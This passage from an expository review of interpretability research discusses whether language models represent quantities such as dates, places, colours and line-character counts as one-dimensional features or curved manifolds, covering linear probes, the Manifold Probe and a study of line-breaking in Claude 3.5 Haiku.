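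Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. Earlier work had found that linear probes could recover the release year, latitude and longitude. For the titles, the best-predicted function was close to the year itself, but the probe could also predict several others, which wouldn't be possible if the years lay along a straight line. For the places, one function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, those for time roughly picked out decades, and many of those for place picked out single states. The decades were only loosely separated, as the R² on new titles was between 0.34 and 0.44.

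The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a song from the 1970s differs from one from the 1990s in style as well as date. If Llama had a feature for disco, a probe could recover a function that peaks in the 1970s even if the date itself lay on a straight line. Modell also steered Llama by adding points on the curve to its activations, which made it more likely to complete a sentence about a release date with the target year. This shows that the directions affect the answers, but it doesn't separate dates from styles, since steering towards disco would also make years in the 1970s more likely.

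The representation of a simple quantity can also be curved. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network trained on images of a car in a valley to predict the next image from the car's state and a push to the left or right. The car's position is a single number, but the vectors for different positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car travelled smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. However, images of the car at distant positions share few car pixels, so the curve may come from the images rather than from anything the later layers need.

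Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, distinguish the benefits of extra dimensions from those of curvature. They trained a one-layer network to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The network first has to select the largest number by comparing dot products between the numbers' vectors. The most economical code for this step is a single ray on which larger numbers have longer vectors. The network then has to report which number it selected by scoring each of the 1,000 possible answers and choosing the highest. A ray fails at this step because lengthening the vector multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same answer always scores highest.

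The trained network solved this by identifying the number with dimensions other than its main direction of variation, which followed the number's size. Hindupur and colleagues kept a number's component along that main direction and replaced the rest of its vector with the corresponding part of a larger number's vector. The network then output the larger number at 92% of the positions where this could happen, while the swap changed its selection at under 3%.

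However, as Hindupur and colleagues point out, a straight line that misses the origin can provide the extra dimension without a bend. If number n has the vector u + nv, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and answer j has the readout vector jv − (j²/2)u, then answer j scores nj − j²/2, which is highest when j = n. The network can therefore name every value on a straight line, provided it compares many scores instead of applying a threshold to one. A similar curve also appeared when the readout could add a constant to each score, even though a ray also works in that case. A bend would help a network read more functions, but that benefit doesn't explain why the bend appeared in this experiment.

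### Colours, dates and years in order

To test the topological prediction, Modell and colleagues looked at one feature inside a language model and two in text embeddings. For the embeddings, they used an OpenAI model that turns each text into a unit vector with 3,072 entries. They embedded every date of the year, from "1st January" to "31st December", and a sentence for each of a large set of colour names. In the first three principal components, each set formed a rough loop. The colours ran from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange and back to red, as on a colour wheel.

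The colour loop depends partly on the choice of colours, which excluded names with low saturation or high brightness, names taken from things such as fruit, and some further outliers. Greys belong in the middle of a colour wheel, so if they were included, the expected shape would not be a loop. The plot supports the claim that hue is circular when the other aspects of colour vary less.

The years are the more exact test. Engels and colleagues had used an SAE to isolate the activations for twentieth-century years in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. Modell and colleagues linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance along these links from the average position of 1900. The order along the curve matched the calendar with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation above 0.99. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share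 in the wrong order, so about 98.5% of pairs were ordered correctly.

That is strong evidence that GPT-2 keeps the years in sequence, but years on a straight line would give the same result. The evidence for bending is the plot, in which the years wind through all three dimensions. The loops in the embeddings don't show which account is right, since Peng and colleagues could rebuild a ring of dates from twelve separate month features.

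### Curve detectors

The oldest well-studied case comes from vision. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds most to curves in one orientation, and its response fades gradually as the curve turns away from that orientation. The paper used artificial curves to test any orientation, as well as other properties. Colour made little difference, and the neurons tolerated a wide range of sizes. As the curve turned and one neuron's response faded, another's rose, so together the neurons covered the full range of orientations.

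If one treats the ten responses as a single vector, each orientation has its own direction and a full turn traces a loop. This is closer to a true continuum than the weekdays are, because intermediate orientations exist and produce intermediate responses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) points out that the network could have used fewer neurons, storing the angle in one or its sine and cosine in two. With ten overlapping detectors, a later neuron can pick out a narrow range of orientations by giving weight to just one or two detectors, which is much harder with a sine and cosine pair.

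Someone who prefers single directions can count the same neurons as ten features, but there is nothing special about the number ten. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in the orientations these neurons cover, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that an SAE trained on the network found more detectors inside those gaps. Chris Olah and Josh Batson, who wrote the 2023 note, were more sympathetic to separate units. In their toy problem, they saw hints that a network given a circle of possible features breaks it into discrete pieces, which they suggested may be what people mean by "features". They called these results extremely preliminary.

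### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the picture to a whole activation. In their additive mixture of manifolds, the activation is

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

where each m is a point on one manifold, each f places that manifold in activation space, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one input. The set of all possible totals is called a Minkowski sum. If the weekdays lie on a circle and temperature on a line segment at right angles to it, their sum is the surface of a cylinder, and a Tuesday at 20 degrees is one point on it. If every manifold is a ray, the one-direction model returns. Superposition carries over as well. A space of 768 dimensions has room for 384 circles in orthogonal planes, and any more have to overlap.

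This formula is looser than Modell and colleagues' because it has no separate term for intensity. It allows a number line on which doubling Tuesday gives Thursday, which fails Olah's test of linearity. Bhalla and colleagues present it as a model they can reason about exactly, and don't claim that it holds for real networks. They did find curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, a later model in the same family. They used template sentences in which little besides the chosen concept varied, so the plots show each shape without most of the other features that accompany it in ordinary text.

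They are equally careful about the word "manifold", which they call "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a smooth manifold looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space wherever one zooms in far enough. Researchers, however, see a cloud of points near something curved, and some representations may not fit the definition. Engels and colleagues cite work by Adam Shai and others in which a small language model arranged its predictions in a fractal, which stays intricate at every scale. A fractal can still be a metric space, so Modell and colleagues' definition of a feature covers it even where "manifold" would be the wrong word.

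A mixture could also contain both kinds of feature. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, write the activation as a sum of ordinary directions plus a sum of multidimensional terms. They add that curved terms can arise from ordinary directions. If the intensities of two directions vary freely, their sums fill the whole wedge between them, but if one intensity always falls as the other rises, the sums may cover only an arc across that wedge. One can describe the arc as a single curved feature or as two one-dimensional features whose intensities depend on each other.

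## The view that both descriptions fit one object: how a model counts characters

If one arc can be read as either a curved feature or two one-dimensional features, the two accounts may describe the same thing. Chris Olah came close to this view in Anthropic's July 2024 notes, which distinguished "linear" from "one-dimensional". If a feature meets both of Olah's conditions, the ray for each value is in effect a one-dimensional feature, and Olah calls the whole "something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features". Someone who only wants to detect Tuesdays, or to steer a model towards Tuesday, can use a single direction on either account. Olah therefore takes successful probing and steering as evidence that features are linear, whether or not they are one-dimensional.

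On the curve, however, no ray is privileged. Counting each ray as a feature gives infinitely many features, with no reason to prefer Tuesday's ray to the one just beside it. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one multidimensional feature over several one-dimensional features that occur together. Olah leaves open whether a curve might also have a privileged basis, meaning a small set of rays especially natural for describing every position on it.

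Weekdays are a poor test of either idea because they have only seven values, and researchers have so far found no activations between them. A character count that runs from 1 to 150 is a much better test. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which Anthropic first posted in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen, Olah and colleagues traced such a count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. They concluded that a list of features and a curve are "dual lenses on the same underlying object".

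### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Source code, old emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. A model trained on such text has to predict the line breaks along with the words, but it gets no direct information about width. Its input is a list of integers, one per token, and a token can be one character long or a dozen.

The main example in the study is a short text with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two,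 and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a varied collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Four descriptions of the count

The team started from a dictionary of ten million features learned with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of these features rose and fell smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. On the word "called" in the example, two of them fired, one active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. Most counts activate two neighbouring features, and the ranges get wider as the count increases.

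The second description is a six-dimensional subspace. To find it, the researchers averaged the activations after the early layers separately for each count from 1 to 150, then ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The third description is a twisting curve within this subspace, along which the averages lie in order. The fourth is a set of 150 logistic probes, one per count. Each probe gives its count a score, and a further step turns the 150 scores into probabilities.

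| Description | How it gives an estimate of the count | What the team used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dictionary features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding out which quantities the model tracks |
| Six-dimensional subspace | Where the activation falls when projected into it | Changing the count during a run |
| Curve in the subspace | The nearest point on the curve, with the length of the projection as confidence | Seeing how the model builds and compares counts |
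| 150 logistic probes | A probability for each count | Analysing the weights of single attention heads |

The descriptions agree well. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks at the features' directions. Two or three neighbouring features were enough to place each of the 150 counts. The claim of duality holds only up to the error in this reconstruction.

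None of the descriptions gives the count precisely at this stage. The logistic probes had a root mean squared error of about five characters after the second layer. An ordinary linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.985 at the same point. Without a plot of the averages, that score would look like strong evidence for a number line.

By Olah's standard of continuity, the result favours a curve over ten separate features, because a count of 50 has no feature of its own and lies between two counts that do. But Haiku only has to represent whole numbers of characters, so the experiment can't show whether the curve is continuous or a row of 150 closely spaced points.

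### From the count to the line break

Haiku builds and uses the count with attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each earlier token, a head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and the earlier activation by another, then takes the dot product of the results as that token's score. The higher the score is relative to the other tokens' scores, the more the head copies from that token.

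The counting starts in the first layer. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends only to the last line break and writes a vector that stands for counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, when it no longer attends to the break, it writes a vector for a count of about 40, roughly the length of eight average tokens. It adjusts this estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are long or short. Other heads do the same with different starting points. Each head's output lies close to a single ray, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

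Next the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. Haiku stores the width on the line-break tokens, also as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues fitted 150 probes for the width and compared their directions with those of the count probes. In the ordinary activation space, the direction for each count was most similar to the direction for the same width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. They then passed both sets of probes through the two matrices of a head that helps to detect the end of the line. The maximum similarity rose to nearly 1 and shifted to where the width was slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

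The head uses the same pair of matrices for every line width, and they in effect rotate one curve onto the other with an offset. If the offset were five characters, a count of 45 would line up with a width of 50, and a count of 95 with a width of 100. In both cases the head would attend strongly to the earlier line break, which would signal that the line is nearly full.

A single head of this kind leaves some distances ambiguous. The first one the team examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output again lies close to a line. The sum of these outputs forms a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced.

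The model compares the characters remaining with the next word about nine tenths of the way through its layers. Haiku represents the characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and both curves are almost straight. This makes it easy to check whether the token fits. Suppose i characters remain and the next token has j, and the model stores them as i·r + j·s, where r and s are orthogonal vectors of length one. The dot product with r − s is i − j, which is negative exactly when the token doesn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues found a separating plane of this kind from average activations and tested it on real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen place where a line break belongs scored higher than a randomly chosen place where none belongs. Some of the remaining errors come from the model's uncertainty about the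 next word. The team also expects that the model has another mechanism for words made of several tokens, but they did not find it.

### Changing the count

The activations could have this structure without the model using it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main components of the count from the activations in one early layer, and compared the effect with removing a random subspace of the same size. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a subspace can also remove parts of unrelated features, which would make the result hard to interpret. They consider this less of a problem here because the count is active on nearly all tokens, which leaves little room for other features in the same dimensions.

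In a more precise experiment, they replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" text. If h is the activation and μ₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42, the new activation for some other count c is

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, setting the count on the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. "Aluminum" and its full stop would fit if the count were 40 or less. Changing the count only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a line break. Replacing the number of characters remaining in a similar way also worked.

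A less direct test used the string "@@", which separates sections in listings of changes to computer code and which some of the counting heads also attend to. Putting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line lengths drew these heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction of the line break. The team then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that disrupted it strongly were mainly strings used in code.

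These experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses the subspace. They don't favour the curve over the ten features, because replacing μ₄₂ with μ₉₀ moves the activation along the curve and also switches one pair of features off and another on. Separating the two descriptions would require moving the activation to places that are consistent with only one of them.

The descriptive results hold in other models, with some differences. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several open-weight models. Linear probes for the position in the line reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2, which also predicts the line breaks poorly. The average activations again lay on a curve, and SAEs for Llama and Gemma contained features that each peaked at a particular position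 and together covered the whole line. The span of the selected features contained nearly all of the curve in both models.

T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so these findings are only correlations. It also used a single line width. When every line has room for 150 characters, the number remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe for one quantity is equally a probe for the other. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the activations make one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width T-Tech chose. A model that tracked how full the line was could produce the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by varying the width.

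### Why one dimension would not do

A count is a single number, but the model represents it in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for this, one about comparing counts and the other about telling them apart.

Suppose the model stored the count i as i times one vector, and the width k as k times another. An attention score between them would be a constant times i·k. At a count of 45, a line of width 100 would get twice the score of a line of width 50, although the shorter line is nearly full. Because the score rises with both numbers, no single threshold would mark "five characters left" across different widths.

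On a circle, the model can do better. Put the count i at the angle ωi and the width k at the angle ωk, and let the head rotate the count by ωe. The dot product is then

cos(ω(k − i − e))

which is highest when k is exactly e more than i, whatever the width. Six dimensions have room for three such circles, turning at once, twice and three times the basic rate. If the head rotates each by the matching angle, all three cosines peak at the same place and the combined peak is sharper.

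This works only if a linear map can move every point on the curve along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this is impossible for most strongly bent curves but approximately possible for Haiku's. Sines and cosines explained at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as possible. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the gap to the wider spacing that sines and cosines ignore.

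The argument works against a ray through the origin but is weaker against a straight line that misses the origin. If the model adds a constant to its code, the head can take the dot product of (i, −1) and (1, k) to get i − k, the difference it needs. This score rises steadily as the line fills up, and a later layer could apply a threshold to it. The score cannot peak at the same distance for every width, because an attention score between two straight codes contains only i, k and their product, and a peak that follows the width needs at least their squares. So the need for rotation depends on Haiku's use of several heads that each respond to a different distance. Haiku makes its final decision using nearly straight codes and a subtraction.

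The argument from resolution applies to every straight line. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to stand out from the noise in the activations. With 150 counts at equal steps along a ray from the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first. Such differences in length are hard to use in a network that keeps rescaling its activations, because rescaling leaves only the angle. A straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so 150 counts on it would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer and still keep all its points at a similar distance from the origin.

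At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own dimension. That would use 150 dimensions, and a small counting error would produce a vector unrelated to the right one. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two extremes, and Gurnee and colleagues show that compressing the counts into fewer dimensions produces a ripple in the curve's shape.

The characters remaining provide a rough check on the argument from resolution. The team fitted probes only for distances below 40, where two dimensions hold 92% of the variance. With 150 counts, six dimensions hold 95%. However, T-Tech found that three dimensions held 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, for counts that went just as high. Those models' activations predicted the count less accurately than Haiku's did, so the models may represent it at a lower resolution.

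### Which description is simpler

Gurnee and colleagues prefer the curve to the dictionary as a description. A dictionary breaks the model into many small pieces with many interactions between them, so an account that relies on it alone is true but needlessly complicated. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax". For example, when a head compares count and width, ten features for each quantity can produce up to a hundred interactions, while on the curve the same head performs one rotation with one offset.

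Using the curve shortens the description of what the model does, but the curve takes at least as much space to write down as the features. Its 150 points in six dimensions are 900 numbers, while ten directions in the same subspace are 60, plus a record of when each feature is active. A formula would be shorter than the list of points, but sines and cosines fit the curve only approximately.

The geometry also led to a successful prediction. A single head's output can't bend more than the inputs it combines, so after finding one head that compares count and width, the team predicted that others must supply the remaining curvature, and then found them. Following the interactions between features could have led to the same heads, but a list of features gives less reason to expect them.

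The features were more useful for finding the quantities in the first place. The team had begun with probes and interventions but made little progress because they didn't know what to look for. They fitted one-dimensional probes to a mixture of the token's position and the line width. They had not yet distinguished the width from the character count, and they did not expect Haiku to store the width only on line breaks. The team found the right quantities with the feature dictionary, but dozens of its features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell these features apart only after measuring them on text with known line widths.

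"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" also acknowledges that the geometric approach takes a lot of a researcher's time and is straightforward only for a known quantity that varies continuously. Drawing the curve required sorting activations by character count, and nobody knows how to sort activations by irony or legal relevance. The paper relies entirely on features for the part of the computation that works out that the next word is "aluminum", so even its shorter account of line breaking combines curves for the four numerical quantities with features for the words. Describing a curve as separate features therefore does add complexity where the parameter is known, but the study doesn't estimate how often that is the case.

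### What the two descriptions still disagree about

Each side of the original dispute can accept the duality. Peng and colleagues treat individual features as more basic, and a curve as a pattern in how strongly they are active together. To show this, they plotted the intensities of eight colour features from an SAE, without their directions. The intensities for 374 saturated colours formed a loop much like the one in the original embeddings. They had picked the features and filtered the colours after looking at the data, so the result shows that features can carry the shape but gives little evidence of how reliably they do. Bhalla and colleagues treat the curve as more basic. In their view, a single feature covers only a patch of it, and several different sets of features could cover it equally well.

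These positions differ on Olah's question of whether there is a privileged basis, and the counting study provides some evidence. Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the character count into features with very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues called the division "in some sense canonical". If any set of rays were as good as any other, different dictionaries would probably divide the curve in different places. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues can't explain the agreement, because it requires features to occur in all combinations, and features for short and long lines never occur together at the same token.

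Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor from which the other ranges follow. If that is right, the agreement may not extend to hues or dates, which lie on a circle with no starting point. The agreement was also incomplete for the character count, where the team found three features that were all active between about 20 and 45 characters. One responded at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

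When features form a recognisable shape, Prieto and colleagues propose testing whether the shape matches how often the features occur together in the data. January and February often appear in the same passage, so a ring of months may be twelve ordinary features that the network has packed efficiently. A ring that appears without such correlations must come from the computation. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the number of dimensions of the month feature as an open question.

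For character counts, the test's result depends on what one calls a feature. If each count is a feature, 41 and 42 never occur together, because a token has exactly one count, so their closeness must come from what the model does with them. If the features are the ten from the dictionary, neighbours are active together at most counts, and the shape does match their correlations. The test can separate months from counts only after someone has decided what the features are, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

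A more promising difference is which activations each description rules out. Ten independent features could be active in any combination, while the curve allows only neighbours to be active together. Suppose the evidence in a text supported both a count of 30 and a count of 90. The features could represent both at reduced strength, and the 150 probes could show two peaks, but the nearest point on the curve would be a single count, possibly one that the evidence didn't support. If such activations are common, the curve leaves out information that the features keep, but if they never occur, the list of features leaves out a constraint on which features can be active together. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count.

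## What a successful linear probe shows

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the R² of 0.985 for Haiku's character count doesn't mean the count lies along one line. Researchers had earlier used similar scores as evidence that models store quantities along single directions, and Gurnee co-wrote one of the main studies that reported such scores.

### Maps, dates and birth years

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the models newspaper headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art, and recorded the activation at the last token. They trained the probes to predict where each place is, when each figure died, when each work was released and when each headline was published. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

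| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², non-linear probe | Error, block included in fitting | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
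| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The non-linear probes, small networks with 256 neurons, performed barely better than the linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" in a way that a linear function can decode.

A linear probe could predict the latitudes of cities even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, with nearly orthogonal directions. A probe could add up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude, and so give every city the latitude of its country's centre. The countries' positions would come from the labels used to fit the probe.

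To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole blocks of data, such as one country or one decade, and checked the probe on the missing block. The last two columns of the table give the error as the share of entries whose predictions fell closer to an entry's true value than its own prediction did, so guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but it stayed well below 0.5. The probe typically put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could also have features for larger regions that cross borders. They conjectured that the model stores a place as a combination of nearby reference points, on a mesh with several levels of detail. Such a mesh is closer to a surface covered by many local directions than to one axis for latitude and one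 for longitude.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions in activation space that vary most closely with a chosen quantity, in this case the model's own answer to a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?". In Llama 2 13B, seven of these directions predicted the birth year with an R² of 0.91. Elevation was the exception among the six properties, with an R² of 0.43.

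Heinzerling and Inui call any low-dimensional subspace a "direction" and acknowledge that theirs have more than one dimension. But needing several components to predict birth year doesn't show that birth year occupies several dimensions, because the method combines the components into a single weighted sum, and some may only cancel out other features. In the earlier example with "Tuesday" along (1, 0) and "meeting" along (0.6, 0.8), the method's first component is (1, 0), which also picks up "meeting". The method needs a second component to remove the contribution from "meeting", even though "Tuesday" has only one direction.

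They also added multiples of single components to the activations. For Popper, who was born in 1902, moving along the fifth component changed the answer from 1880 to 2012 in almost perfect order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The first component, which correlated most closely with the answers, worked less well, and moving along it in one direction produced 1619 several times and then 1888. Across 100 people, edits along a birth-year direction changed birth years with an average correlation of 0.84, but also changed death years with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that side effect is reasonable, since people born later usually die later.

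### A line and a curve with the same score

Suppose two networks each store a value z between 0 and 1 as a point in a plane. The first places it at (z, 0), on a straight line, and the second at (z, z²), on a parabola. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) recovers z exactly from both.

Next, we fit a probe for (z − ½)², which is large at both ends of the range and zero in the middle. On the line, a probe can only compute a constant plus a multiple of z. The target is symmetric around ½, so it has no correlation with z, and the best probe predicts the average every time, with an R² of 0. On the parabola, the weights (−1, 1) and the constant ¼ give z² − z + ¼, which equals the target, so the R² is 1.

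| Measurement | Line, (z, 0) | Curve, (z, z²) |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe for z | 1 | 1 |
| R² of a probe for (z − ½)² | 0 | 1 |
| Variance along the first principal component | 100% | 98.4% |
| R² when predicting the activation from z | 1 | 0.97 |
| R² of a probe for z, with noise | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| R² of a probe for (z − ½)², with noise | 0 | 0.53 |

Only the probes for (z − ½)² clearly distinguish the two networks. Comparing linear with non-linear probes for z would not distinguish them, because the linear probe already recovers z perfectly from the parabola. For the same reason, Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison could not have detected this kind of bend.

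The last two rows add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate. This hardly affects the probe for z but lowers the other probe's R² on the curve by almost half, because the parabola deviates only slightly from a straight line. So a modest score for an extra function is still evidence of a bend, as long as it persists on new inputs and nothing else in the activation explains it.

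High scores for z also have a more basic weakness, because a linear probe can score highly even on a network that has learned nothing. If a network computes enough random functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth function of that input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where the input encoded a point in a square. Once an untrained network had about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered the point almost perfectly.

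This objection applies mainly to quantities that are smooth functions of the input, such as an object's position in an image. It is weaker against the probes for birth years, since nothing in an untrained network connects Popper's name with 1902. In their survey, Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between information being present in an activation and being linearly decodable. They add that the meaning of a score depends on the decoder's complexity.

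Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the activation's variance the value predicts. In networks with 1,024 features, this reverse R² was about 0.2 without training, 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 after training without the penalty. But in a language model, the reverse test can't distinguish a line from a curve. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a value stored faithfully along a curve fails their tests, but a single straight direction that shares the space with hundreds of other features also accounts for little of the variance.

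### The Manifold Probe

The more useful test is therefore which other functions of the value a linear probe can read. In the example, (z − ½)² was a convenient choice, but for release dates nobody knows in advance which functions to try. Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, learns them from the data. It assumes that each activation has the form

x = φ(z) + η, with φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z and η is everything else in the activation.

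For the first function, the method chooses f, the weights w and the constant b together, so as to minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz

The sum runs over the examples. The second term penalises large weights, and the third penalises functions that wiggle. f must have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, which rules out getting a perfect fit by setting everything to zero. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the ones before it.

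This problem has an exact solution. Write f as a weighted sum of fixed, smooth building blocks, f(z) = β·h(z), so that finding f means finding the list of weights β. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the activations and H the matrix whose rows are the lists h(zᵢ), with the average subtracted from each column. For any given β, the best w comes from an ordinary penalised regression. Substituting it back leaves the quantity βᵀMβ to minimise, where

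M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ₂S and A = X(XᵀX + λ₁I)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix A turns a list of target values into the probe's predictions, so I − A gives the errors, and S expresses the penalty on wiggling. With Σ = HᵀH/n for n examples, the solutions satisfy the generalised eigenvalue problem

Mβ = νΣβ

The solution with the smallest eigenvalue ν gives the function that a probe predicts best, and successively larger eigenvalues give functions it predicts less well. Without the penalties, ν/n equals 1 − R² on the fitted data.

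The direction uₖ is then the average of fₖ(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄) over the examples, where x̄ is the average activation. Because the functions are uncorrelated, the other terms of the curve contribute nothing to this average. In the noiseless example, the method would find one readable function on the straight line and two on the parabola.

### Decades, states and release years

Modell tried the method on titles and place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, using half of each set for fitting and half for testing. In all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, the best-predicted function of the release date had almost the same R² as the year itself, which confirms Gurnee and Tegmark's result.

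For places, three functions were much easier to predict than the rest. If Llama stored the country as a flat map, every readable function would be a constant plus multiples of latitude and longitude, and at most two such functions can be uncorrelated. The third therefore requires a bend in the map or some other feature that depends on location.

Modell rotated the five best functions of time and 32 functions of place, which produced functions for decades and states. This is legitimate because any rotation of the functions describes the same curve. The method, Varimax, favours functions that are close to zero for most values.

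The method may partly explain the decades. Rotating five smooth functions that cover seventy years will tend to produce peaks one or two decades wide, even if decades have no special role in the model. The states are more interesting because Gurnee and Tegmark gave a similar warning about countries. A model with one feature per state and no map would also produce functions that pick out states.

For the steering test, Modell used 1,400 titles, 200 from each decade. Each prompt ended where the work's release year would come next. Modell added 100·φ(z), using only the first three functions, to the activation in one layer at the title's last token, and repeated this for every layer and 70 target years. Modell measured success by the probability that Llama gave a year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's decade, then fell sharply after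 layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Llama was about as likely to answer with a year as it was without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

Simpler edits can change years too. Heinzerling and Inui changed them by editing single components. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the output of one neuron in Llama 2 7B, whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, and changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. To favour the curve, an experiment would have to compare steering along it with steering in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues make this comparison for weekdays and months in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

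### When other features vary with the value

The proof behind the Manifold Probe relies on z being independent of everything in η. For fixed weights w, the best f(z) is the average prediction over all inputs with the value z, which is

w·φ(z) + w·m(z) + b

where m(z) is the average of η over those inputs. If η is independent of z, then m(z) is a constant vector and b can absorb it. The probe then finds only functions that belong to the curve. Otherwise, it finds functions of φ(z) + m(z), and the data alone don't show which part a function comes from.

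In the earlier disco example, suppose the network represents the year along direction v and disco along direction d. If a share p(z) of the works from year z are disco, the average activation for that year is zv + p(z)d plus a constant. These averages form a curve, even though both features are one-dimensional.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results give a reason to worry about this. They fitted probes for release dates without one kind of work, such as books, and then tested them on that kind. In Llama 2 7B the error rose from 0.224 to 0.305, although the predictions stayed in roughly the right order. They suspect the error rose because songs, films and books are unevenly spread over time. If so, the fact that a title is a book is evidence about its date, and any feature that distinguishes books from songs contributes to m(z). Fitting the Manifold Probe to songs alone would remove this problem, but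 not the one with disco.

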